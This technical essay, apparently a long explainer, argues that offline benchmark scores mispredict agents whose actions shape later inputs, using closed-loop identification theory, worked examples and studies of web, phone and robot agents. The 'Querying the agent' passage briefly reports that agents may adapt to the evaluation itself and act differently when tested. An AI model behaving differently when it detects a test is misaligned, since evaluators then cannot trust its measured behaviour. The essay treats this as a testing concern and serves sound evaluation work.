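# Why offline test scores mispredict agents that act on the results of their own actions

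## What an offline score measures and what feedback changes

An agent is a system that repeatedly receives an input, chooses an action and receives a new input that depends on that action. A program that books restaurant tables through a website is an agent, and so is a robot arm that picks up a ball. The environment is everything that responds to the agent's actions, such as the website, the ball, a road or a human user. The agent's policy is the rule, usually probabilistic, for choosing an action based on its history, which consists of all the inputs and actions so far. For an agent built on a language model, the history is the text in the model's context.

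An offline test grades an agent's outputs on recorded inputs, which the agent cannot change. The result is called an offline score, or open-loop score. In a closed-loop test, the agent's actions take effect, in the world or in a simulator, and determine its later inputs. One such run over many steps is called a rollout. Offline tests are popular because they take less time and effort. A rollout on a real robot takes minutes of attention and a reset by hand, as Cowling points out in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026). But offline scores often mispredict closed-loop performance, for reasons explained by closed-loop identification, the part of control theory that studies what data gathered under feedback can reveal about a system.

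### One task, graded twice

Mind2Web, a standard offline benchmark for web agents, consists of tasks that people carried out on real websites, stored as page snapshots and the actions they took. The usual metric on such benchmarks is the step success rate, which *GoClick* (2026) defines as the proportion of recorded steps at which every parameter of the agent's action matches the record. Agents can also be graded on whole tasks, which they pass only if they match every step.

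Suppose the task is to book a table for Friday, and the person who recorded it typed the city before picking the date. If an agent opens the date menu first, the offline test counts an error, even though either order works. The test then shows the next recorded page, with the city already filled in, as though the agent had typed it. Now suppose the agent picks Saturday by mistake. The offline test counts one error and shows the next recorded page, where Friday is selected. On the live site, Saturday stays selected, and the booking will be wrong unless the agent notices and changes it.

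Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built a live counterpart, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 working websites. They point out that on cached pages an agent cannot explore and can only follow the annotated path. AndroidWorld, a similar benchmark for phones, executes the agent's actions in running apps. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) describes those actions as determining every later screen.

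An agent that takes action a after history h receives the grade g(h, a). The offline score is the average of g(h, a) over recorded histories, which come from the logging policy, the person or agent whose actions produced the data. The closed-loop score is the average of the same g over histories that the tested agent produces itself. The two averages agree if the agent behaves as the logging policy did, or if the quality of its actions does not depend on the history. Otherwise they can differ, because the record omits situations that the agent would reach and the logging policy did not, starting with those that contain the agent's own mistakes. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, list what offline scores leave out in robotics: state changes that depend on the robot's actions, the accumulation of errors, recovery and physical contact.

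Strict matching creates a second discrepancy, which usually lowers the score. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) notes that grading against one reference path ignores other valid paths and the ability to recover. *MobiBench* (2025) measured this effect by running one phone agent on the same AndroidWorld tasks live and against a single recorded path. The recorded-path test understated the agent's success rate by 16.09 percentage points, or about half. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) cites a web agent whose success rate was 12% offline and 36% on live sites, and calls offline task success a lower bound on the true rate. This is correct for whole tasks as long as the site still behaves as it did in the record, because an agent that matches every recorded step would follow the same successful path live. A step score gives no such bound, because an agent can match 99% of recorded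 steps and still be unable to recover after the one it misses.

### Feedback during use

In control theory, the plant is the thing under control, such as the air in a room, and the controller is whatever acts on it, such as a thermostat with its heater. A disturbance is an outside influence on the plant, such as an open window. Feedback returns the measured result to the controller, which uses it to determine the next action. For the booking agent, the website is the plant, the policy is the controller and an unexpected pop-up is a disturbance. Other assignments are possible. *CyberCorrect* (2026), which treats a language model's self-correction as a control problem, makes the model the plant, its errors the disturbance and the correcting prompt the control input.

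The feedback that matters for offline scores occurs while the agent is in use. Gao and colleagues distinguish a robot's execution, when new observations can change the next action without changing the model's parameters, from training, which uses records to update the parameters for later decisions. An agent with frozen parameters can therefore score well offline and perform badly when its actions affect what it observes next. Training a model on its own outputs is a separate problem.

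Experiments do not always separate the effect of feedback during use from the effect of retraining. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) tested two systems that predict which household objects a person will want moved and move them in advance. They measured performance with the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrong actions and equals 1 for perfect performance. On recorded households, the systems scored 0.634 and 0.677. In a simulated home, where a language model played a resident who could accept, undo or redirect each move, they scored 0.216 and 0.002, and the second system made far more work than it saved. Patel and Chernova attribute the drop to the robot's effect on the home and the resident. That is plausible, but they also retrained both systems every five days on data that included the robot's own actions, so the drop cannot be attributed entirely to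 feedback during use.

### Two agents with the same offline score

In a simple model of this effect, an agent errs with probability e0 after a correct step and e1 after a wrong one. Agent A has e0 = e1 = 0.01, so a mistake doesn't change its chance of erring on the next step. Agent B also has e0 = 0.01, but its e1 is 0.8, so one mistake usually leads to another.

Let p be the long-run share of wrong steps. A wrong step follows either a correct step, with probability (1 − p) × e0, or another wrong step, with probability p × e1. In the long run the share stays constant, so

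p = (1 − p) × e0 + p × e1, which gives p = e0 / (1 − e1 + e0).

For agent A this is 1%. For agent B it is 0.01 / 0.21, or about 4.8%. The average run lengths give the same answer. Agent B averages 100 correct steps before it errs and 5 wrong steps before it recovers, so about 5 of every 105 steps are wrong, which is 4.8%.

An offline test on error-free histories gives 1% for both agents because it measures only e0. Even a million such histories would give a precise estimate of e0 but no information about e1. In control theory terms, the data do not identify e1. If e1 were 0.95, the long-run error rate would be 17%, and if it were 0.99, the rate would be 50%, with an offline score of 1% in both cases. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) uses the same two-state model for teams of language models that revise their answers, with "contamination" for e0 and "recovery" for 1 − e1, and makes the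 corresponding point that nobody can estimate a conditional rate from an empty group.

If a single error ruins a 20-step task, both agents succeed with probability 0.99²⁰, about 82%, and the offline score predicts this accurately. Their success rates differ on tasks that allow recovery, which include most work on a computer. For example, a wrong date on a form is harmless if the agent corrects it before submitting it.

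A constant e1 is a simplification. Patel and Chernova analyze a harsher model, in which every error permanently adds a fixed amount to the error rate, so the robot eventually errs at every step. This result depends on the strong assumption that the robot never recovers. For language agents, there is at least evidence that one deviation makes the next more likely. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, found that a tool call outside the set that most successful runs use raises the chance that the next call is also outside it by 22.7 percentage points.

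It is hard to estimate e1 from summary results. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) applies a two-rate model to whole attempts at a task, assuming that a failed attempt stays in the context and makes errors more likely in the next one. From a coding agent's success rates after one attempt and after three, Yang derived a per-step error rate of 0.034 on the first attempt and 0.239 after a failed one. The model fits both success rates almost exactly, but a close fit is expected when two free rates are fitted to two numbers. Agents that restarted with a clean context also gained much less from retrying than they would have if attempts were independent. Yang attributes this to hard tasks remaining hard on each attempt, which could also explain some of the jump to 0.239.

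Even a closed-loop total isn't enough to work out the two rates, since an agent with e0 = e1 = 0.048 has the same long-run error as agent B. Reitich (2026) works through a real case in *Correction and Corruption*. GPT-4 got 191 of 200 arithmetic word problems right at first and 183 after reviewing its own answers. That net loss of eight could come from anything from no corrections and 8 spoiled answers to 9 corrections and 17 spoiled answers. To separate the rates, a tester has to log whether each answer was right before and after the review.

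### Three things one might want to predict

People use offline scores to estimate an agent's absolute success rate when deciding whether it is good enough to use, to rank several agents when choosing among them, or to find out whether a new version is better than the old one. A score that is always 16 points too low gets the success rate wrong, but it still ranks agents correctly and shows whether a new version is better. In the two-rate model, though, all three predictions can fail.

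| Agent | e0 | e1 | Error rate on error-free histories | Long-run error rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| B | 0.01 | 0.80 | 1% | 4.8% |
| C | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2% | 2% |
| B after an update | 0.008 | 0.90 | 0.8% | 7.4% |

The offline figure for agent B is off by a factor of almost five. Agent C looks twice as bad as B offline but is actually less than half as bad. The update to B looks like an improvement offline but makes the agent err 50% more often.

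The usual measure of agreement between rankings is a rank correlation, most often Spearman's rho. Rho is 1 when two tests put the same systems in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and around 0 when they are unrelated. For n systems without ties, it equals 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences between each system's ranks on the two tests.

*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) gives offline step scores and live AndroidWorld success for six phone agents. Listed from worst to best on the live test, the agents rank 2, 3, 1, 6, 4 and 5 offline, where 1 is the lowest score. The squared rank differences sum to 12, so Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 72/210, or 0.66. With only six agents, a random ordering would do at least as well about one time in eleven. The best three agents are also within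 1.1 points of each other on the live test, little more than one of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, so their live order may be due to chance.

In a robot study with more runs, Cowling trained four kinds of policy to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket, then compared their scores on 25 held-out demonstrations with their results in 930 rollouts on a real arm. The offline score measured error, so if it predicted success well, the correlation (rho) between the two would be near −1. Across five model lines (one kind of policy appeared in two versions), each trained on 200 demonstrations, rho was +0.90. The line with the lowest offline error succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts across the whole study. Part of the reversal may have arisen because Cowling scored the policies over different numbers of future steps. But SmolVLA and π0.5 were scored over the same number and had nearly equal offline errors, 4.98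 and 5.11. They succeeded in 38% and 73% of rollouts.

A strong correlation between offline error and success can also mislead. Within one policy type, ACT, Cowling found a rho of −0.88, but the number of training demonstrations alone would produce −0.89, because more data both lowered the offline error and raised success. Among ACT models trained on the same number of demonstrations, offline error had no detectable relation to success.

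Of the three, the direction of a change is the easiest to predict from offline scores, at least when the change is large. *WorldToken* (2026) studied 50 policies in simulated kitchens and found that one change in the training setup improved both offline error and closed-loop success in all ten matched comparisons. It also warns that small differences in offline error are a weak basis for ranking models.

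An offline test can miss even a large change in a policy's performance if the change concerns situations outside the recorded data. Cowling's demonstrations began with a short pause before the human operator moved the arm. Cutting that pause from the training data raised one policy type's success from 2 of 40 rollouts (5%) to 34 of 70 (49%), while its offline scores looked slightly worse. (The offline scores are not strictly comparable because the two sets of held-out recordings contained different frames.) With the pause left in, the arm never left its rest position in 96% of rollouts. A policy that stays still receives nearly the same picture at the next step, so it will very likely stay still again, which corresponds to an e1 close to 1 in the two-rate model. No demonstration contains an arm that never starts, because the operator always moved it.

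## Identifiability: what data gathered under feedback can determine

Control engineers often face gaps like the one in Cowling's demonstrations. They want a model of a plant, meaning a rule that predicts the plant's next output from its past inputs and outputs, but they often have to fit it to records made while a controller was choosing the inputs. These records don't show what the controller prevented. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, give the usual reasons for using them anyway. Factories often can't remove their controllers for an experiment because of safety or production needs, and in an economy or a living body the feedback is part of the system.

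A quantity is identifiable if only one value of it is consistent with the data. In the early 1970s, engineers disagreed about whether feedback made identification impossible, because several common methods failed on closed-loop records. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying a plant with one input and one output under a fixed, linear, noise-free controller, with no signal from outside the loop. Their 1976 survey found that some methods give correct estimates in many feedback cases, and that the most accurate experiment may even require feedback.

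### Two plants with the same record

Suppose y is the temperature of a vessel, in degrees above or below its target, and u is the heating, with negative values for cooling. Each minute,

y(t) = a·y(t−1) + b·u(t−1) + e(t).

Here a is the share of a deviation that remains after a minute without heating or cooling, b is the effect of one unit of heating, and e is a random disturbance. The controller sets u(t) = −k·y(t), where the gain k determines how strongly it reacts. Substituting this into the first equation gives

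y(t) = (a − b·k)·y(t−1) + e(t).

The temperatures depend on a and b only through a − b·k, so that number is all anyone can learn about the plant from the record.

Suppose k = 0.8 and the vessel is either a water tank or a chemical reactor. The tank has a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, so without control a deviation shrinks by 10% a minute. The reactor has a = 1.3 and b = 1.0. Without control, its deviations grow by 30% a minute because hotter reactants release heat faster. With this controller, half of any deviation remains after a minute in both vessels, so the same disturbances produce identical records.

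| Gain k | Share of a deviation left after a minute, tank | Share left after a minute, reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Suppose someone lowers the gain to 0.2 to save energy. Ten minutes after a disturbance, about 11% of the deviation remains in the tank, while in the reactor the deviation has grown to 2.6 times its original size and is still growing. Even a million minutes of data gathered at k = 0.8 would not show which outcome to expect.

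Gustavsson and colleagues discuss an example of the same form and point out that knowing k doesn't help determine a and b. Because the heating is always −0.8 times the current temperature, no calculation can separate the effects of the two on the next temperature. Every pair a = 0.9 + 0.8c and b = 0.5 + c fits the data equally well, for any number c.

If a were known from another source, the data would determine b. Data from a second gain would determine both. For the tank, k = 0.8 gives a − 0.8b = 0.5 and k = 0.4 gives a − 0.4b = 0.7, so a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, proves that any two different gains give a unique answer for this plant. A hundred minutes at k = 0.4 are enough to estimate the tank's 0.7 with a standard error of about 0.07, which puts the reactor's 0.9 nearly three standard errors away.

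A more complicated controller can also remove the ambiguity. Suppose the controller reacts a minute late, so that u(t) = −0.8·y(t−1). Then

y(t) = a·y(t−1) − 0.8·b·y(t−2) + e(t),

and a and b appear in separate terms. The random disturbances alone now make both identifiable, with no second gain and no outside signal. Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković (2009), in *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems*, extend this result to plants with several inputs and outputs, provided the controller is complex enough relative to the model.

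That proviso matters because the model may leave something out. Suppose a third vessel has a longer memory, y(t) = 0.9·y(t−1) + 0.4·y(t−2) + u(t−1) + e(t). Under the late-reacting controller, its temperatures match the tank's exactly, but without a controller they would grow without limit. Gustavsson and colleagues show that such matching plants always exist under a fixed, linear, noise-free controller. The controller keeps some combination of inputs and outputs at zero, here u(t) + 0.8·y(t−1), so adding a multiple of this combination to the plant's equation gives a different plant that produces the same data. An engineer therefore can't confirm from the record that the plant was identifiable, and must learn how much memory it has from another source.

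Since the 1980s, engineers have divided the question of identifiability in two, as Bazanella and colleagues explain. A model structure is identifiable if different parameters always give different models. Data are informative if only one model in the chosen set could have produced them. The vessel's equation is identifiable, but data gathered with a constant gain of 0.8 are not informative.

### When the record describes the controller

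In the vessel's record, heating is strongest when the temperature is lowest. Someone who read this as cause and effect would conclude that heating makes the vessel colder. At k = 0.8, the relation is exactly y = −1.25·u for both the tank and the reactor, because the factor −1.25 is −1/k, which is set by the controller.

The mistake is easy to make because a feedback loop contains two relations between the input u and the output y, as *Robust Identification of Process Models from Plant Data* (Goodwin, Agüero and colleagues, 2008) explains. Let G be the plant's response, K the controller's response, v the disturbance in the output and r a signal that enters the input from outside the loop. The plant gives y = G·u + v. The controller gives u = r − K·y, which rearranges to y = −u/K + r/K. Both equations hold at once, so a method that only looks for a relation between u and y can find either.

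Spectral analysis, a standard method, often finds the wrong one. It compares input and output frequency by frequency, from slow drifts to fast fluctuations. The input spectrum is the power of the input at each frequency, and the cross-spectrum measures how input and output vary together there. In an open loop, the ratio of cross-spectrum to input spectrum converges to G. Under feedback it converges to something else, which follows from the loop equations that Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, a lecture at Linköping University, sets out:

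(G·Φr − K*·Φv) / (Φr + |K|²·Φv).

Φr and Φv are the spectra of the outside signal and the disturbance, and K* is the complex conjugate of K, which equals K when the controller is a plain gain. The expression is a weighted average of G and −1/K, with weights Φr and |K|²·Φv. If there is no outside signal, Φr is zero and the expression equals −1/K.

A little outside variation may not be enough. Suppose someone adds random heating to the tank with the same variance as e. A steady unit of heating eventually warms the tank by b/(1 − a) = 5 degrees, so the ratio should be 5 at the lowest frequencies. But slow disturbances also build up in the tank, making Φv 100 times as large as Φr at those frequencies. The ratio is therefore (5 − 80)/(1 + 64), or −1.15, which has the wrong sign.

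Goodwin and colleagues describe a company that had this problem with a metal caster, where a valve controls the height of molten metal in a mold. The company fitted models to data from normal operation and used them to design a new controller, which performed very poorly. The estimated response was close to the negative inverse of the old controller. Adding a test signal to the valve's input solved the problem, even though the engineers then discarded most of the data and used only the data at the test frequencies.

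The usual error bars do not account for bias caused by feedback. In Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), students apply spectral analysis to 10,000 closed-loop measurements. At finer frequency resolutions, the estimate has a peak that the true system lacks, yet the stated uncertainty is low. The stated uncertainty covers only random error, and collecting more data reduces that error but not the bias.

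### Three methods of estimation

The tank's record with added heating contains enough information to find a and b, even though the spectral ratio gives the wrong sign. An ordinary least-squares fit of the tank's equation would converge to a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. This is an example of the direct method, which ignores the feedback and fits a model that predicts each output from earlier inputs and outputs. It works because the next disturbance is independent of everything the controller has done so far.

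If the data are informative and the model can describe both the plant and the disturbance, the direct method is consistent, meaning its estimate converges to the true plant as the record grows. This holds even if the controller is unknown, nonlinear or changing. The method's weak point is the disturbance model. In Enqvist's example, which used 10,000 samples from a simple plant under feedback, a model with the correct plant equation but no description of how successive disturbances are related gave a biased estimate. Adding that description made the estimate accurate. In open loop, the simpler model would have been good enough. Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* that disturbances in real systems are often too complex for the direct method's assumption to hold.

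The indirect method avoids that problem but requires a known controller and a measured outside signal. Engineers estimate how the whole loop responds to the outside signal, which is an open-loop problem because the signal doesn't depend on the output, and then solve for the plant. With an outside signal r in the input, the vessel's equation becomes y(t) = (a − b·k)·y(t−1) + b·r(t−1) + e(t). If the loop's estimated coefficients are both 0.5 and the gain k is 0.8, then b = 0.5 and a = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. For linear plants, the method is consistent even with a wrong model of the disturbance. But an error in the assumed controller causes an error in the plant estimate. An engineer who believed the gain was 0.7 would get a = 0.85.

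The joint input-output method treats both u and y as outputs of one larger system, driven by noise and, if there is one, an outside signal. If that signal is measured, dividing the response of y to it by the response of u gives the plant, even when the controller is unknown. Anderson and Gevers (1982), in *Identifiability of Linear Stochastic Systems Operating Under Linear Feedback*, studied a harder case, in which the controller is unknown, perhaps a human operator, and nobody can inject a measured signal. The joint method can then recover both plant and controller from the noise in the loop, without an equation chosen in advance, but the controller must be linear, stay the same over time, and have some noise of its own. The direct method allows a controller that changes over time. Meroi and colleagues describe joint methods as largely confined to linear systems.

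Forssell and Ljung's *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999) derives most of these methods from a single approach, prediction-error fitting, with different parameterizations of the plant and the noise. A thesis, *Properties and Usage of Closed-loop Identification Methods*, finds that the indirect and joint methods are never more accurate than the direct one. None of them can add information that the record lacks. According to Gustavsson and colleagues, if the maximum likelihood method, a version of the direct method, can't identify the plant from u and y, no other method based on the same measurements will. Uninformative data therefore mean repeating the experiment, whereas a poor choice of model can be corrected by fitting the same data again.

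### From plants to agents

In terms of agent testing, the vessel is an environment, the controller with gain 0.8 is the logging policy, and the controller with gain 0.2 is a new agent that a tester wants to evaluate offline. The tester knows the agent's whole policy, which is one number, and has unlimited recorded data, but still can't tell whether the agent will hold the temperature steady or let it run away.

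Predicting a closed-loop score involves two unknowns, the agent and the environment. The agent is usually easier to study, because a tester can put any history into a language model's context and sample the next action as often as they want. This involves no feedback, so the problems above don't arise. A tester can't do the same with the environment unless they have a simulator or a site they can reset. Often they have only logs of actions taken by someone who was reacting to the environment.

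Querying the agent has pitfalls. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) treats the system under test as the whole deployment, including the model and its settings, the prompt, procedure documents, tools, permissions and environment, and notes that changing any of these may change the runs. A tester who samples actions with a different prompt or set of tools is therefore studying a different policy. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when agents adapt to the evaluation itself, more data from the same kind of test can't resolve the resulting ambiguity. A model with fixed parameters and settings gives the same action probabilities for the same history, whether or not it is being tested, so the risk is that histories written by a tester contain clues that real ones don't.

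To see what the tester needs, write x₁, x₂ and so on for the agent's inputs, a₁, a₂ and so on for its actions (unrelated to the coefficient a), and h₁, h₂ and so on for its history just before each action. The probability of a particular run of three steps is

p(x₁) · π(a₁ | h₁) · p(x₂ | h₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | h₂) · p(x₃ | h₂, a₂) · π(a₃ | h₃).

The π terms are the agent's policy, and the p terms are the environment's responses. Each additional step in a run adds one term of each kind. Replacing the logging policy with a new agent changes every π term but leaves the p terms unchanged.

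A tester can predict a closed-loop score if they know the policy and how the environment responds at every history the new agent can reach. They can then calculate the probability of every run, and so the average of any grade over those runs. They do not always need to know this much. For instance, if the agent's actions do not affect its later inputs, the tester needs to know only how the inputs evolve on their own, which they can learn from the logs.

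An average offline score supplies very little of this. Two booking agents might each match the record at 95% of steps. When they depart from it, one opens the date menu before typing the city, and the other presses a button that clears the form. Their offline scores are equal because the score counts mismatches without registering what the agent did instead. The score also doesn't show how the agent acts on the pages that follow a departure, or how the site responds to the clear button, which the person who made the record never pressed. If each step of a 20-step task carries the same 5% chance of a departure, the agent stays on the recorded path in about 36% of runs, and the score doesn't determine the outcome of the other 64%.

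The tester could keep the full logs and use them to fit a model of the environment, such as a simulated website or customer. That helps, but the −1/K problem can reappear. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), a position paper on learned models that predict what a robot will observe, specifies that for fitting to be safe, the log must record every action and all the information on which the controller acted. These conditions are realistic for fully instrumented simulators and many tabletop robots. When they aren't met, the correlation between an action and what follows may not reflect the action's effect.

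Suppose a support worker offers refunds to callers who sound angry, and the log contains only transcripts. Angry callers cancel more often, so refunds precede many cancellations in the log. A simulated customer fitted to these transcripts could cancel in response to refunds, and an agent that offers them would score badly in the simulation even if refunds actually reduce cancellations. The caller's tone corresponds to the disturbance v, since it affects both the worker's action and the outcome. More transcripts of the same kind would only make the simulation reproduce the mistake more precisely.

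### Where the analogy is loose

The most explicit use of closed-loop identification for language models is in an appendix to *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026), in which several models train at once and share experience. In one variant, a model learns from another's outputs as though it had produced them itself, which Liu and colleagues compare to applying an open-loop method to closed-loop data. In another variant, the models share only reward statistics, which reduces noise in training but brings in no new solutions. Liu and colleagues compare this to an engineer measuring the same loop more accurately without exciting it in new ways.

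They call this a "structural analogy about data under feedback" and caution against taking it literally, because classical identification estimates a fixed plant, while they study a policy that training is still constructing. The analogy fits offline tests better than it fits training, because the agent's parameters don't change during a test and the website or the road has definite responses for the tester to estimate.

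Data gathered under feedback is harder to interpret when the environment includes people who adapt. *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (2026) studies devices that decode a user's neural signals while the user learns to control the device. Updating the decoder changes the situations the user meets, which can change the estimate of the user's behavior even if the user still follows the same rule. Without further assumptions, nobody can attribute the change to the user. Logs from an assistant whose users have gradually learned how to phrase their requests would have the same problem.

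A larger difference is that most of the theory concerns linear plants that don't change over time. In the vessel, twice the heating has twice the effect, so an engineer who knows its two coefficients can predict its behavior at every gain, even untried ones. On a website, the response to choosing Friday implies little about the response to clearing the form. Ten possible actions at each of 20 steps give 10²⁰ action sequences, too many to record, and a language agent's next action can depend on anything in its history. Predicting responses to unrecorded actions therefore requires an assumption about which situations are alike, and linear theory doesn't help in choosing it.

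Methods exist for nonlinear plants. Meroi and colleagues fit neural networks to closed-loop data from plants whose output can depend on the entire past input, and their models outperform direct methods when the data have little variation or the noise is correlated with the input. But the method requires a known controller and numerical signals, and the standard guarantee of consistency applies only in the linear case. These conditions are still far from those of an agent working with a customer or a code repository.

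The basic ambiguity also arises in nonlinear systems. Two booking sites that differ only in what their clear button does will produce the same logs as long as nobody presses it. The remedy used for the vessel works less well here. A second gain was enough to predict the vessel's temperature under any other gain, but logs from a second user of the booking site add direct evidence only about the pages that user reached.

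## Excitation: how much the inputs must vary

Either a second gain or a late-reacting controller made it possible to tell the tank from the reactor, because each broke the fixed relation between the heating in a given minute and the temperature in that minute. Excitation is variation in the inputs rich enough to reveal how a system responds. If a loop doesn't produce enough of it, engineers can add a probing signal, which is variation they choose independently of the feedback.

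### Persistent excitation

Suppose a heater affects the temperature over several minutes, so a model of the vessel has one coefficient for each of the last n inputs. The data can't determine these coefficients if some weighted sum of the n inputs is zero throughout the record, because adding any multiple of that sum to the model wouldn't change its predictions on that record.

The condition that rules this out uses the vector of the last n inputs, φ(t) = (u(t−1), u(t−2), …, u(t−n)), and the matrix R, which is the long-run average of φ(t)·φ(t)ᵀ. If the inputs average zero, R is their covariance matrix. Hu, Zachariah and colleagues (2025) use the standard definition in *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems*, under which a signal is persistently exciting of order n if R is positive definite. This means that wᵀRw, the average square of the weighted sum wᵀφ(t),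 is greater than zero for any weights w that are not all zero.

| Signal | Highest order | Weighted sum that is always zero |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | u(t−1) − u(t−2) |
| Sine wave of frequency ω | 2 | u(t−1) − 2cos(ω)·u(t−2) + u(t−3) |
| White noise | No limit | None |

For a sine wave of height 1 and n = 2, R has 1/2 on its diagonal and cos(ω)/2 elsewhere. Its determinant is sin²(ω)/4, which is positive. At n = 3 the determinant is zero, because any two successive values of a sine wave of known frequency determine the next. White noise values are uncorrelated, so R is the variance times the identity matrix, which is positive definite for every n.

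*Identifiability and informative experiments in open and closed-loop identification* (Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković) defines the same property by counting the frequencies in a signal. A constant has one frequency, zero, and a sine wave has two, ω and −ω. A sum of ten sine waves with different frequencies therefore has order 20.

### When noise is enough

In a feedback loop, random disturbances also move the inputs, and sometimes this noise provides all the excitation needed. In *Identification and the information matrix*, Gevers, Bazanella and colleagues worked out when this happens for common types of linear model with one input and one output. Suppose the model predicts the next output from the last n_a outputs and the last n_b inputs, and the controller uses the current output, n_x earlier outputs and n_y earlier inputs. Noise alone is enough if n_x is at least n_a or n_y is at least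 n_b. Otherwise the engineer must add an outside signal whose order is at least the smaller of n_a − n_x and n_b − n_y, so a simpler controller can require a higher-order signal.

The vessel's equation has n_a = n_b = 1. With a fixed gain, n_x and n_y are both zero, so noise is not enough and the engineer needs an outside signal of order 1. The late-reacting controller needed no outside signal because it has n_x = 1.

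A signal of order 1 can be a constant, and a constant can be enough to tell the tank from the reactor. At a gain of 0.8, one extra unit of heating raises the average temperature by 1 degree in the tank and 2 degrees in the reactor. The engineer can use this difference only if they know what the average would have been without the extra heating. Otherwise, the heating has to change during the record, for instance by a step halfway through.

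The order of excitation an engineer needs depends on the model they fit, even if the plant is simpler than the model. In one simulation, Gevers and colleagues could identify a plant with a constant signal when the model had the right number of coefficients. When they added two coefficients to the model, they needed a sine wave. An engineer who knows less about a plant therefore needs more excitation to identify it.

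A delay in the plant can help in the same way as a delay in the controller. If heating takes an extra minute to act, the next temperature depends on the current temperature through a and on the previous one through b, so the engineer can estimate a and b separately. But the engineer has to know about the delay, because a model that allows heating to act after either one minute or two has three unknowns, and the record determines only two numbers.

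Noise that is sufficient in theory may still be too weak in practice. In *Minimal Required Excitation for Closed-Loop Identification*, Shardt and Huang simulated 5,000 seconds of a heated tank with a 30-second delay, 100 times at each of several sampling rates. They estimated the tank's time constant, a measure of how slowly it responds, which had a true value of 200 seconds. When they changed the target temperature once during the run, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 5.5 seconds. Without the change, the standard deviation was 90 seconds, even after they discarded estimates above 400 seconds. If errors shrink with the square root of the record's length, noise alone would need a record roughly 270 times as long to give the same precision as the single temperature change.

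### Exciting one input of several

Many plants have several inputs, and some are expensive to disturb. Bazanella and colleagues give the example of a factory whose controller has one target for product quality and another for production rate. The operators can vary the rate for a while, but they don't want to sell products of varying quality.

In a plant with two inputs and two outputs, varying only one target can be enough, because the controller and the plant pass its effects on to both inputs. Bazanella and colleagues did this in a simulation and came within 5% of the accuracy they had planned for. An older theorem seemed to require a signal on every target, but they explain that it used an unnecessarily strict definition of identifiability. That definition requires the estimate to converge for every model that could contain the true plant, however many coefficients the model has, but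 engineers always choose a model of limited size.

Mišković, Karimi and colleagues prove in *Closed-loop Identification of Multivariable Systems* that exciting every target, rather than only some, never makes the estimates less accurate and usually makes them more accurate. The proof assumes that the disturbances in different outputs are unrelated and that the outputs share no coefficients.

### The cost of probing

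A probing signal disturbs the process it is meant to measure. Suppose an engineer adds white noise r, with standard deviation σr, to the tank's heating at a gain of 0.8. As in the indirect method, the next temperature then contains an extra term, b·r(t−1). Since r is unrelated to both the temperature and the disturbance, the standard error of b after N minutes is about σe/(σr·√N), where σe is the standard deviation of e. The variance of the temperature is (σe² + b²·σr²)/(1 − 0.5²). With σe = 1 and N = 400, the standard error is about 0.05/σr and the variance is (1 + b²·σr²)/0.75.

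| σr | Standard error of b | Variance of the temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | b is not identifiable | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.42 |

The tank's b is 0.5 and the reactor's is 1.0. That difference equals one standard error under the weak signal and five under the strong one. The strong signal raises the temperature's variance by about 6%.

Without r, the heating still has a variance of 0.85, but none of it helps the engineer estimate b. *Asymptotic Variance Expressions for Closed-Loop Identification* (Gevers, Ljung and Van den Hof, 2000) shows more generally that, for models with many coefficients, only the part of the input's variation that comes from an outside signal makes the estimate of the plant more precise.

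Good behavior therefore conflicts with informative data. An operator whose job is to keep the temperature steady will want to leave r at zero, but then no record is long enough. A gentler signal spreads the same total disturbance over more time. To reach a standard error of 0.1 with σr = 0.1, the operator would need 10,000 minutes, about a week, instead of 400. In both cases, the added variance multiplied by the number of minutes is 33 squared degrees.

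The better option depends on how much the operator values time relative to steadiness. Bombois, Scorletti and colleagues (2006), in *Least costly identification experiment for control*, therefore look for the experiment that reaches a required accuracy while minimizing the time it takes, the performance lost to the added signal, or a combination of the two.

Hu and colleagues instead let the operator limit how far probing may move the output. At each step, their method uses its current estimate of the plant to calculate the range of inputs that would stay within this limit, then applies whichever end of the range should reduce the estimation error more. In simulations, a standard random two-level signal often moved the output by more than 25% of its target. Their method produced an equally accurate model of the plant with much smaller disturbances.

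It did break the limits early in the experiment, though, because predicting how far a probing signal will move the output requires a model of the plant, and that model was still poor.

### Probing signals for agents

A tester can probe an agent's run by changing something at random, such as replacing the agent's click with a wrong one, making a tool fail, altering a page or having a simulated user change their mind. Carrying out an action the agent didn't choose, such as pressing the booking site's clear button, shows the tester how the environment responds, while altering a page or a tool's output shows how the agent responds. A wrong click that takes effect on the site can show both.

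Testers should insert errors at random times, for the same reason that r should be independent of the temperature. If a tester inserts errors only when the agent is already struggling, many of the later steps would have gone wrong without the inserted errors.

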